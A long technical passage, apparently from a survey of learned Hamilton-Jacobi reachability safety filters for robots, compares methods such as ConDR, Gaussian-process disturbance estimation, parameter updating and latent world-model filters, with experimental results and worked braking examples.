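Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and with MADR, a version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated runs against an adversary. They used Air3D, the two-vehicle problem, and Air6D, the same problem described with six variables. They also tested three cooperating vehicles with nine variables and a quadrotor with 13. The horizon was one second, and ε was 0.02 except on the quadrotor, where it was 0.085. On Air3D, a margin of 0.02 is 8% of the collision radius.

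On Air3D, ConDR marked 0.09% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.22% for DeepReach and 2.7% for MADR. It marked 0.71% of the safe states as unsafe, slightly more than DeepReach's 0.59%. Each network then served as a switching filter for a vehicle that otherwise flew straight. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
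| Air3D, pure pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Air3D, learned adversary | 21.5% | 4.0% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Air6D, pure pursuit | 14.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Air6D, learned adversary | 16.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Three vehicles | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

In pure pursuit, the other vehicle turns towards the evader as fast as it can. The runs in the first four rows start from states that the grid solution marks as safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. In the last two rows, some collisions may have been unavoidable. The learned adversary came from a DeepReach network and isn't the true worst case, so a stronger opponent might cause more collisions.

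ConDR did this without intervening much more often than the others. DeepReach and MADR could also reach zero collisions on Air3D with a higher threshold, but they intervened 60% to 80% more than ConDR. Caution alone did not prevent collisions. When Givens and colleagues trained with only the first of the three averages and no margin, the network marked every state as unsafe. The filter then constantly overrode the controller, and 34.8% of runs ended in a collision, about twice as many as with no filter. The filter's safe control depends on the slopes of V̂, which were no longer useful.

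In the test of model error, the pursuer was faster than the filter assumed by a fraction M, and the evader was slower by the same fraction. The test covered networks trained with margins ε of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. Collisions stayed about level until M reached roughly ε and then rose. With no margin, the filter deteriorated almost as fast as DeepReach. The overlap between the computed and the true unsafe set fell roughly in proportion to ε, so each increase in the margin made the computed set somewhat less accurate.

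The match between M and ε is consistent with the theorem, but it isn't a general rule, because M is a fraction of the speed and ε is a rate of change of V. When one vehicle chases the other at speed v, the mismatch raises the closing speed by 2Mv, and the resulting change in the Hamiltonian depends on the slopes of V̂. For faster vehicles, the same ε would cover a smaller M.

The trained networks don't meet the theorem's conditions everywhere. In 200,000 random samples per system, 1% to 3% had a residual above zero, compared with 25% to 52% that broke the corresponding conditions for DeepReach and MADR. The theorem sets a stricter limit, a residual of at most −ε, so at least as many samples must fail it. On the quadrotor, about 1% of samples had a residual above 0.158, nearly twice the margin meant to absorb model error.

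## Estimating the model error from data and checking it during operation

A disturbance set D, like ConDR's margin ε, protects only against errors no larger than the engineer assumed. A robot can measure its own errors while it runs, so the engineer can replace that assumption with an estimate. Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, compares this to a beginner driver, who drives slowly and brakes often at first, then becomes less cautious as she gets to know her own abilities and other drivers. A robot can become less cautious too early, so it needs a way to detect that its estimate was wrong.

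### From measurements to a disturbance set

Fisac and colleagues estimate the model error d(x) from flight data. The robot records its state and control, uses successive measurements to work out how fast the state is changing, and subtracts the rate the model predicts. The remainder is a measurement of d at that state. For example, if the model predicts that a coasting car keeps its speed, but the car gains 1 m/s every second because the road slopes down towards the wall, then d is 1 m/s² there.

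These measurements are noisy. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the computed acceleration can be off by 1 m/s², which is as large as the effect of the slope.

A Gaussian process turns scattered, noisy measurements into an estimate of d at every state, with an uncertainty attached. It treats the values of d at any list of states as jointly normally distributed. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the values at two states are related. With a single length scale, the kernel that Fisac and colleagues use is

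k(x, x′) = s² exp( −|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²) ),

where s is the typical size of the error and ℓ is the distance over which it changes noticeably. Suppose the estimate starts at zero everywhere and the robot measures a value y at x₁ with noise variance n². The estimate at any other state x is then normal with

mean m(x) = k(x, x₁) y / (s² + n²),  variance σ²(x) = s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + n²).

With more measurements, matrices replace the single numbers. The table shows the result for one measurement of 1 m/s², taken 60 metres from the wall, with s = 1 m/s², ℓ = 10 metres and n = 0.2 m/s².

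| Distance to wall (m) | Estimate of d (m/s²) | 95% interval (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.58 to 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.58 | −0.99 to 2.16 |
| 30 | 0.01 | −1.95 to 1.97 |

The measurement says a lot about the road where the car took it and almost nothing about the road 30 metres further on.

The disturbance set D(x) is the interval m(x) ± zσ(x), with z chosen so that the interval contains d(x) with probability p. If d has several components, D(x) is a box with one interval per component, and the intervals must be wider so that together they contain all the components with probability p. For p = 95%, z is 1.96 with one component and 2.24 with two. A grid solver computes V for this D(x), the robot collects more data, and the cycle repeats.

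### One level set can be enough

The estimate will be poor where the robot has rarely been. Fisac and colleagues' level-set result, mentioned earlier, limits the harm. If D(x) contains the real error at every state where V = α, for some α ≥ 0, then the optimal safe control can keep the real system in the set V ≥ α, even if D is wrong everywhere else.

The proof reuses the continuity argument for the switching filter. V can't drop below α without first equaling α, and at states where V = α, u* keeps V from falling for every disturbance in D(x), including the real error. Errors at other states don't matter, because the filter accepts any control where V > α and the system never reaches states where V < α.

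The argument needs the gradient of V on the level set, but the theorem guarantees a gradient only at almost all states. It could miss the entire level set, which normally has zero volume. A real filter also checks the state only at intervals, so V can fall below α before the filter acts. D must therefore also be correct in a band below the level set, about 4 metres deep for the earlier car at 20 m/s.

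Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, as the model assumes, but at only 1 m/s² on ice that covers the last 10 metres before the wall. The value of an approaching car is V = p − v²/16, so every state with V ≥ 10 is at least 10 metres from the wall. The model is therefore accurate for all states with V = 10, which are on the dry road or at the very edge of the ice. A filter with α = 10 and continuous monitoring stops the car before it drives onto the ice, however slippery the ice is. With checks every 0.1 seconds, α should be about 14.

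With α = 0.5, the same car at 20 m/s starts to brake 25.5 metres from the wall. It reaches the ice at 12.3 m/s and hits the wall at 11.5 m/s.

If the brakes instead deliver only 6 m/s² on every part of the road, V falls under full braking on every level set, so no choice of α meets the condition. With a threshold of 10, a car at 20 m/s still stops before the wall because it loses only 8.3 metres of V while braking, but a car at 30 m/s hits the wall at about 10 m/s.

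### Global and local confidence

The result doesn't specify which level the filter should use. Computing a new V can also take seconds or minutes, while new measurements arrive all the time. Between updates, Fisac and colleagues keep the old V and D and use the new data to revise the probability that D still contains the real error. They leave the kernel's settings unchanged during this period. The uncertainty σ then depends only on where the robot took its measurements, so a surprising value shifts the mean but doesn't widen the interval.

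Their global test computes γ(x), the probability that D contains the model error everywhere on at least one level set of V between 0 and V(x). The task controller may act while V is positive and γ is above a threshold γ₀; otherwise the filter applies u*. If the Gaussian process describes the error correctly, this gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe for all time.

γ is hard to compute. A level set contains infinitely many states, so the test has to sample some of them and find the probability that D is right at all of them at once. The numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite can handle about 25 samples, so they suggest treating each level separately, with about 25 samples each, and using the highest probability as a lower bound on γ. That many points may describe a level set well when there are two state variables and the set is a curve, but with four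 variables it is a three-dimensional surface, and 25 points come to fewer than three in each direction.

The probability that D is right at every state can also be much lower than the probability that it is right at any one state. If D is right with 95% probability at each of 25 states and the errors are independent, the probability that it is right at all of them is only 28%. Neighbouring states usually have similar errors, which raises this figure. In the independent case, a joint probability of 95% would require intervals of ±3.08σ instead of ±1.96σ, and the wider D would shrink the safe set.

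The local test needs much less computation because it computes only λ(x), the probability that D(x) contains the real error at the current state x. Suppose D(x) runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s², and new data change the error estimate to 1.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Then λ(x) is about 82%. If the threshold is 90%, the filter takes over because λ(x) is below it.

A high λ means only that V is unlikely to fall at this moment under the safe control. If the car once crept onto the ice at 1 m/s and recorded how slippery it was, the global test gives low confidence for every level set below V = 10, because they all cross the ice. The safe control therefore takes over when V drops to about 10, which at 20 m/s is 35 metres from the wall. The local test covers only the road under the car, which is dry and familiar at that point, so the car can drive on until it can no longer stop before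 the ice. The local test guarantees lasting safety only if the level-set condition also happens to hold.

Under either test, the task controller regains control if confidence recovers. When the filter intervenes, Fisac and colleagues apply u* rather than the smallest sufficient correction, because u* gives the largest predicted rise in V and so leaves some margin if the model is wrong.

Akametalu (2017) describes in slides a simpler check from 2014 that needs no new probabilities. The robot starts with the smallest of many candidate unsafe sets. When it detects that the model is wrong, it enlarges the unsafe set to include its current state, which amounts to raising α to the current value of V. The check reacts only to errors the robot has already encountered, so it would come too late on a first visit to the ice.

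### Three quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on quadrotors flying between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres apart. The model had two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and d was an unknown vertical acceleration. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the controller during flight.

In the first experiment, the controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor immediately fell. The filter used a fixed D of ±1.5 m/s² and did not learn the error. It commanded full thrust in time, and the vehicle never crashed. For a while the filter kept taking over near the floor, which slowed training because the controller's algorithm learns only from the effects of its own commands. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed away under the learned controller, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the intended path.

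The second experiment added the Gaussian process and the local test. After 10 seconds of flight, the program fitted a new D and took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set. This set was too large because D was based on too few measurements. The quadrotor soon measured errors close to the edge of D, so confidence in D dropped and the filter repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the program produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the overrides for low confidence stopped. The local test had made up for the bad estimate, as the whole flight stayed inside the final safe set, even before the program had computed it.

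In the third experiment, D was ±2 m/s² and the program did not recompute the safe set. About 45 seconds into the flight, the team switched on a fan that stood on the floor and blew sideways and slightly upwards at the quadrotor. The model didn't include the fan. Without the online check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor, took over and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

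This is good evidence that the local test can work beyond its guarantee, but the conditions were favourable. The fan's effect grew gradually towards the floor, so the quadrotor measured a small error before it reached a large one. It could also retreat upwards, where the model was accurate. A car that drives onto ice at speed gets no such warning and cannot retreat to where its model is accurate.

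### Estimating a few physical parameters

A Gaussian process has to learn the error separately in each part of the state space, and each new D requires solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again. Herbert and colleagues write that this had limited learned safety analysis to systems of about two dimensions before their faster updates.

If the engineer knows the form of the dynamics and is unsure only of a few parameters, such as the mass of a load, there is much less to learn. Shih and colleagues train a safety policy in simulation that takes the uncertain parameter as an extra input. On the robot, a regression estimates a range of plausible values for the parameter after every step. The program then simulates the safety policy from the current state, once for each value in the range, and takes the smallest margin in any of these runs. If this margin is above a small threshold, the task controller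 may act. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

All the runs use the same policy, tuned to the best current estimate. If the range contains the true parameter value, a policy that avoids failure for every value in the range also avoids it for the true value. Shih and colleagues prove that the simulated margin is then never above the true value function for the same horizon. The proof covers a finite list of parameter values. For a continuous range, they simulate a fine sample and give up the guarantee. Each run keeps the parameter fixed, which avoids the excessive caution of a game in which a parameter such as a spring's stiffness can change during every swing.

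They ran 200 simulated trials for each system to compare this with a filter that kept its first, inaccurate estimate. The table gives the share of trials from difficult starting states that avoided a collision, at the larger of two uncertainty levels.

| System | State variables | Fixed estimate | Updated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
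| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

The two methods did about equally well from random starting states, which were rarely close to danger. The three-link arm still collided in most of the difficult trials. Model error can't fully explain this, because the damped arm did much better even though the model's damping was wrong and was never corrected. Shih and colleagues explain that damping makes it easier to learn a good safety policy, so approximation error probably caused many of the collisions.

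A simulation isolated the effect of the updates, using a car with a true speed of 2 m/s and a first estimate of 1.8 m/s. With a filter that treated the estimate as exact, the car hit the obstacle. With a filter that allowed for every speed from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s and never narrowed this range, it avoided the obstacle but swerved so early that it missed the goal. With updates, it avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

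In another test, a two-link arm learned to reach a target with a model-based method, which uses the estimated dynamics to plan movements. Adding the safety constraint reduced collisions from 21% to 4% of 100 runs. Both versions updated their estimates, so the comparison measures the benefit of the constraint. The safety check took 0.17 seconds per step, longer than the simulation's 0.1-second step, so it would have to run faster on a real arm.

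### Learned models and black-box simulators

Some systems have no convenient formula with only a few unknown parameters. For these, Wang and colleagues learn the dynamics with five neural networks trained on the same data. The nominal model is the average of the five predictions, and D(x) extends three standard deviations to either side, so it is wider where the networks disagree more. Their control-dependent game, described earlier, uses these error bounds.

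On a simulated pendulum with 300 training samples, the computed safe set lay entirely inside the true one, while the set computed from the average model alone did not. Conformal prediction used 5,000 further samples to find a single error bound for all states with 95% coverage. The regions with the largest model error determined that bound, and the resulting safe set was empty.

They then tested the method on a loaded TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. The training data came from 120 drives of about 5 seconds each with random steering. With the average model, the safety controller let the robot leave its test area from both starting states they tried. With the error bounds, it kept the robot inside from two nearby starting states. These four drives show that the bounds can matter, but give little evidence of how often the bounds hold.

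Disagreement between networks is also only an indirect sign of error. Five networks trained without data from ice may all wrongly predict good grip on it. Wang and colleagues call their measure heuristic and acknowledge that the bounds may not match the actual errors.

An engineer with a detailed simulator may not need to learn a separate model, even if the simulator is a black box that returns the next state for any state and control without revealing its equations. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, note that the Hamilton-Jacobi equation uses the dynamics only through the Hamiltonian H. For a state x and a slope vector q, their program simulates a step of length Δ from x under each of many controls, and takes the largest value of q · (x′ − x)/Δ, where x′ is the next state. This approximates H(x, q) for a system with no disturbance.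 A network trained on these values then replaces H in an ordinary solver.

If the dynamics are affine in the control and each input has its own limits, trying the combinations of extreme inputs is enough to compute H. For other systems, trying only the extremes can make H too low, which is cautious. A skidding car is an example, because braking and steering fully at the same time makes it slide.

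The table shows how much of the state space each method failed to certify as safe, for a simulated car that can skid and a simulated four-legged robot. Smaller figures are better. The first number in each cell is for a maximum failure rate of 1% in the certified set, and the second is for 0.1%.

| Method | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Network for H | 3.5% / 4.3% | 6.9% / 8.4% |
| Extreme controls only | 3.9% / 10.3% | 17.0% / 34.0% |
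| Learned dynamics with error bounds | 5.6% / 5.6% | 11.0% / 17.5% |
| Discounted safety updates | 3.8% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 30.8% |

The third row uses Wang and colleagues' ensemble. Its bounds have to cover the difference between the learned dynamics and the simulator, which enlarges the unsafe sets. Sampling H directly avoids most of this enlargement. But as with any certificate obtained in a simulator, the smaller unsafe sets are not evidence that the system is safer on hardware.

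In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) start from an approximate model and train a real robot, a TurtleBot 2, with minimal human intervention. Their filter measures how much the local mismatch between model and robot affects safety, and becomes more conservative in response. It works with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from controls that another controller chose, so its overrides still provide useful training data, unlike those in the first quadrotor experiment.

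### Errors that the data do not reveal

The 95% probability attached to a Gaussian process interval is reliable only if the kernel suits the error. Fisac and colleagues choose the kernel's settings to make the observed data as likely as possible, but those data may come from a part of the state space where the error changes slowly. Suppose the car has measured zero error on the dry road up to the edge of the ice, which is 10 metres from the wall. With the kernel from the first example, a single measurement at the edge gives an interval of about ±0.5 m/s² two metres further on. The real error on the ice under full braking is 7 m/s², about 25 standard deviations away. The interval is misleading because the kernel describes an error that changes smoothly, while the real error changes abruptly at the edge of the ice. A shorter length scale would make the intervals widen closer to the measurements,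 but it would also shrink the safe set wherever data are sparse.

The filter also limits the data the robot collects near the wall or the floor, because it keeps the system away from failure. This gap is less serious because the level-set result requires accurate bounds along only one level. For the car, an engineer could concentrate measurements around V = 14 and leave the last 10 metres unexplored.

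A shortage of data about the safe control is more serious, because the filter relies on that control. Ordinary driving seldom involves full braking, so even thousands of kilometres of data may contain little information about it. Fisac and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the error doesn't depend on the control, which is false for worn brakes. If the car first brakes hard at V = 0.5 and only then measures a deceleration of 6 m/s² instead of 8, the online check detects the error, but the car still crashes because it can't brake any harder. The engineer could instead have the car brake hard occasionally while it is far from any obstacle.

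Data also go out of date as brakes wear and roads freeze. Fisac and colleagues suggest including time as an input to the kernel, so that old measurements count for less. The intervals then widen again in places the robot hasn't visited recently. This works for slow changes, but the online check has to catch sudden ones, such as the fan. The method in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (2025) infers hidden parameters, such as friction, during operation and adds conformal bounds on the prediction error. Such a method still needs some motion after each change before it can infer the new value. If it takes half a second to recognise ice, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in that time.

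## Safe sets computed in models learned from images

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets slide out. Nobody has practical equations for the dynamics f of the bag and its contents, and no sensor measures the state x, which includes the position of each sweet. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace both with models learned from camera images.

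### Building the problem from recordings

An encoder compresses the current images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that stands in for x. A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the control u. Together they form a world model, which learns from recorded runs without anyone specifying which physical quantities matter. A classifier, trained on images people have labelled as safe or failed, supplies the margin g(z). The discounted safety update works as before, with z in place of x, except that it averages V(z′) over the possible next states that the world model predicts.

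Training starts each imagined run from a recorded image and keeps the run short (25 steps in one test) so that the predictions don't drift too far from the data. The robot doesn't have to cause any new spills during this training.

A positive V now means that, in the futures the world model predicts, the safe policy avoids whatever the classifier labels as failure. Nakamura and colleagues write that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Averaging over next states weakens even this conclusion, as it did in the earlier update for random dynamics.

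V also no longer has physical units, because training pushes g above a fixed positive number for every safe image and below the negative of that number for every failure image. A bag lying flat and a bag about to spill can therefore have the same margin. The thresholds that Nakamura and colleagues use, 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, are tuning choices rather than distances. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* adds that such margins make V non-smooth, which is a problem for filters that intervene gradually. The paper addresses this by limiting the classifier's slope during training.

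### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem for which a grid solver gives the exact answer. They trained the world model on 2,000 random drives. The method wrongly marked 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a network trained on the true state and margin. From 250 safe starting states, the image-based policy avoided the obstacle in 240 and the true-state policy in 246, so with data this complete, working from images reduced performance only slightly.

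In the next task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, V was negative from step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table gives results for 50 starting positions. SQRL, a baseline, uses the same world model but estimates the risk of a violation and overrides the task policy when that risk exceeds a limit.

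| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block toppled | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter reduced the failures from 18 runs to 10, though the difference could partly be chance. Its advantage over the stricter SQRL filter is clearer, because the arm toppled blocks about equally often with either filter, but SQRL rarely let it finish.

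The world model for the bag of sweets was trained on 1,300 recordings from a real arm, including 150 with spills. The task policy was trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, it spilled only one sweet. A policy trained on careful demonstrations spilled sweets in one of 15 runs, with or without the filter.

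### Wrong predictions, wrong labels and missing information

The same filter still worked with bags of other colours and a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised them as similar bags, but the transition model had no basis for predicting how they would move.

Prediction errors can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When the car's recordings contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of the opposite error in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their world model was trained without recordings of a car entering a certain failure region. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the car jumped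 to a safe place in the next predicted image. A value function trained on such images learns that driving in is harmless.

The classifier can also put the failure set in the wrong place. As stated earlier, an error of at most ε_g in the margin changes V by at most ε_g, but nobody has such a bound for a classifier trained on images. Because V depends on the smallest margin, the effect of a mistake depends on when it happens. Missing a spill in one image does little harm if the classifier recognises it in the next, since the sweets stay on the table. A brief impact may appear in only one image, so the classifier could miss the failure entirely by misjudging that image. A false alarm at a state that the robot can't avoid makes every earlier state look unsafe.

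Seo and colleagues used the simulated car to measure the importance of failure data. With 1,000 expert drives that never failed, the classifier was 82% accurate, but the value function was no better than guessing at separating safe states from unsafe ones. Adding 1,000 random drives, which made failures about 11% of the combined data, raised both scores to 97%.

*AnySafe* (2025) lets an operator specify the failure set after training. It defines failures by similarity between latent states, and a calibrated threshold sets the size of the failure set. The method is only as good as the encoder's measure of similarity. When the obstacles' positions are known, the computed distance to them is a more reliable reference than learned similarity. Derajić trains networks to predict only a non-negative amount to subtract from this distance, so the predicted safe set can't include a known obstacle,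 however large the network's error.

Finally, two real states can share one latent state. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. Failure meant heating the wax above 72°C, which an ordinary camera hardly shows. With ordinary images alone, the safe policy failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images added, it lifted the pan every time.

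*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that this limit applies to every filter that depends only on the latent state and the proposed control. If two real states have the same latent state, and a control is safe in one but unsafe in the other, the filter must be wrong about one of them, however good its value network is.

One measure of the problem is the fiber defect, where a fiber is the set of real states that share a latent state. Suppose the latent state records a car's distance from the wall but not its speed, which may be 10 or 20 m/s. At 30 metres from the wall, with brakes that decelerate the car at 8 m/s², the true V is 23.75 metres for the slow car and 5 metres for the fast one. With the slow car as the reference, the defect is the difference, 18.75 metres. A certificate computed for the slow car covers both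 only if its margin is at least that large.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by training the world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, so the robot needed only the ordinary camera after training. It learned how to prevent overheating and lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But it still couldn't tell when it had to act, and it intervened earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera.

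### Treating uncertainty as failure

A Gaussian process or an ensemble can provide a disturbance set when the state has a physical meaning. UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, treats a prediction as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it, so it doesn't need to bound the error in a latent space.

Five or ten small networks each predict the next latent state as a bell curve. The uncertainty score s measures how much these curves disagree. It leaves out the spread that all the networks predict, which reflects randomness in the system and not a lack of data. The margin becomes

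min{ g(z), κ(ε − s) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε the highest acceptable uncertainty. Whenever s exceeds ε, the margin is negative. The safety update then also excludes states from which the robot can't avoid unfamiliar situations.

To set ε for a simulated block task, Seo and colleagues held back 100 recordings and computed the 95th percentile of the uncertainty scores in each. They used the 96th smallest of these 100 values as ε. If a new run comes from the same distribution, then with probability at least 95%, no more than 5% of its scores exceed ε.

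In the block task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode the arm's actions in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. With UNISafe, 8% of runs ended without success or failure, compared with 1% with the ordinary filter.

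Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay the controls from 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can stop known bad actions, but a replay doesn't test whether the arm can still finish the game. UNISafe can also stop the robot and signal for help if the prediction is uncertain even under the safe control.

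### What the calibrated threshold proves

The calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many dangerous predictions the filter misses. An infinite threshold ε would also satisfy the guarantee, because no familiar step would exceed it, but the filter would never detect anything unfamiliar. In a car test whose training data contained no failures, the filter marked 5% of unsafe states as safe at the calibrated threshold. Raising ε by 0.3, which reduces false alarms, increased this to 56%.

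A model's predictions can also be wrong when its uncertainty score is low. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery region where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The score stayed low throughout, and the car collided under UNISafe.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, and acts on the lowest V within that radius. In the slippery region the errors grew, so the filter intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but a single large error may cause a crash. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and a newly slippery road would violate that assumption.

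The radius covers the error in the next state, but V is still computed with the wrong model for every step after that. With the worn brakes from earlier, the error over one 0.1-second step changes V by at most 0.51 metres, but V is 8.3 metres too high at 20 m/s.

Calibrating a filter to limit missed failures requires data that contain failures. Kim and colleagues calibrated one for a robot arm pouring from an opaque bottle that could be full of rice or empty. The filter simulated each proposed motion and rejected it if the predicted probability of a spill was too high. They used 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spills. In 50 tests with a full bottle, 14% led to a spill, both with camera images alone and with an added touch sensor. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of pours, while the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60%.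 The camera-only filter could barely distinguish full bottles from empty ones, so it kept spills close to the target rate by refusing most pours.

Mootz and colleagues state that, in general, limiting the chance of accepting a hazardous action to δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, which is 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The bound also requires new hazards to resemble the recorded ones, so it can fail if a planner learns to exploit the filter's mistakes. Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs at the same δ in a visual navigation task. The design with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

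### Earlier guarantees in a latent space

The contraction proof still holds if the world model is fixed and g is bounded. Discounting introduces the same bias as before, and the network introduces the same approximation error.

The bounds on model error also have a latent version. Mootz and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lutkus and others that a latent barrier function keeps the real system safe if it has a margin proportional to the largest error of the latent dynamics. If several real states share a latent state, the certificate also needs a margin for the fiber defect. But a finite set of recordings doesn't reveal the largest error, and computing the defect requires the true state, so nobody can check that any particular margin is large enough for the bag of sweets.

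Certificates based on random runs also apply to safe sets computed in models learned from images, but runs simulated in the world model only certify behaviour in that model. Certifying the real robot requires runs on the real robot. In 15 such runs, the filter for the bag of sweets failed 4 times.

### Moving a filter to another robot

Collecting this much data for every robot takes a lot of work. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one value network and one safe policy for several two-armed robots. A pretrained encoder describes the scene and each link of the robot's arms, and the method adds each link's velocity and its distance and direction to nearby objects. The policy outputs joint movements rather than hand movements, because the same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's.

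The filter was trained in a simulator, with the distance to the obstacle as the margin, so the results don't reflect errors in a learned world model or failure classifier. The table gives collision rates over five tasks, with an obstacle placed in the robot's path. For the last column, the filter was trained without the robot being tested.

| Robot | No filter | Robot included in training | Robot left out |
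|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter reduced collisions for four of the five robots it hadn't trained on and increased them for Piper. It reduced them even for the Franka-Panda, whose arms have seven joints while all the training robots' arms had six, but the improvement was small. Filters trained on a single robot had an average collision rate of 54.4% on the other four, so training on more robots helped somewhat. The pretrained encoder's training data may have included the robots that Tabbara and colleagues left out.

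Even on familiar robots, about 40% of runs ended in a collision. The discount factor may be partly responsible. With γ = 0.9 and 25 steps per second, the safety game ends after 0.4 seconds on average, so later collisions have little influence on V. The full computation also took 73 milliseconds per step on the GPU used in the experiments, while a real robot running at 25 steps per second would have only 40 milliseconds.
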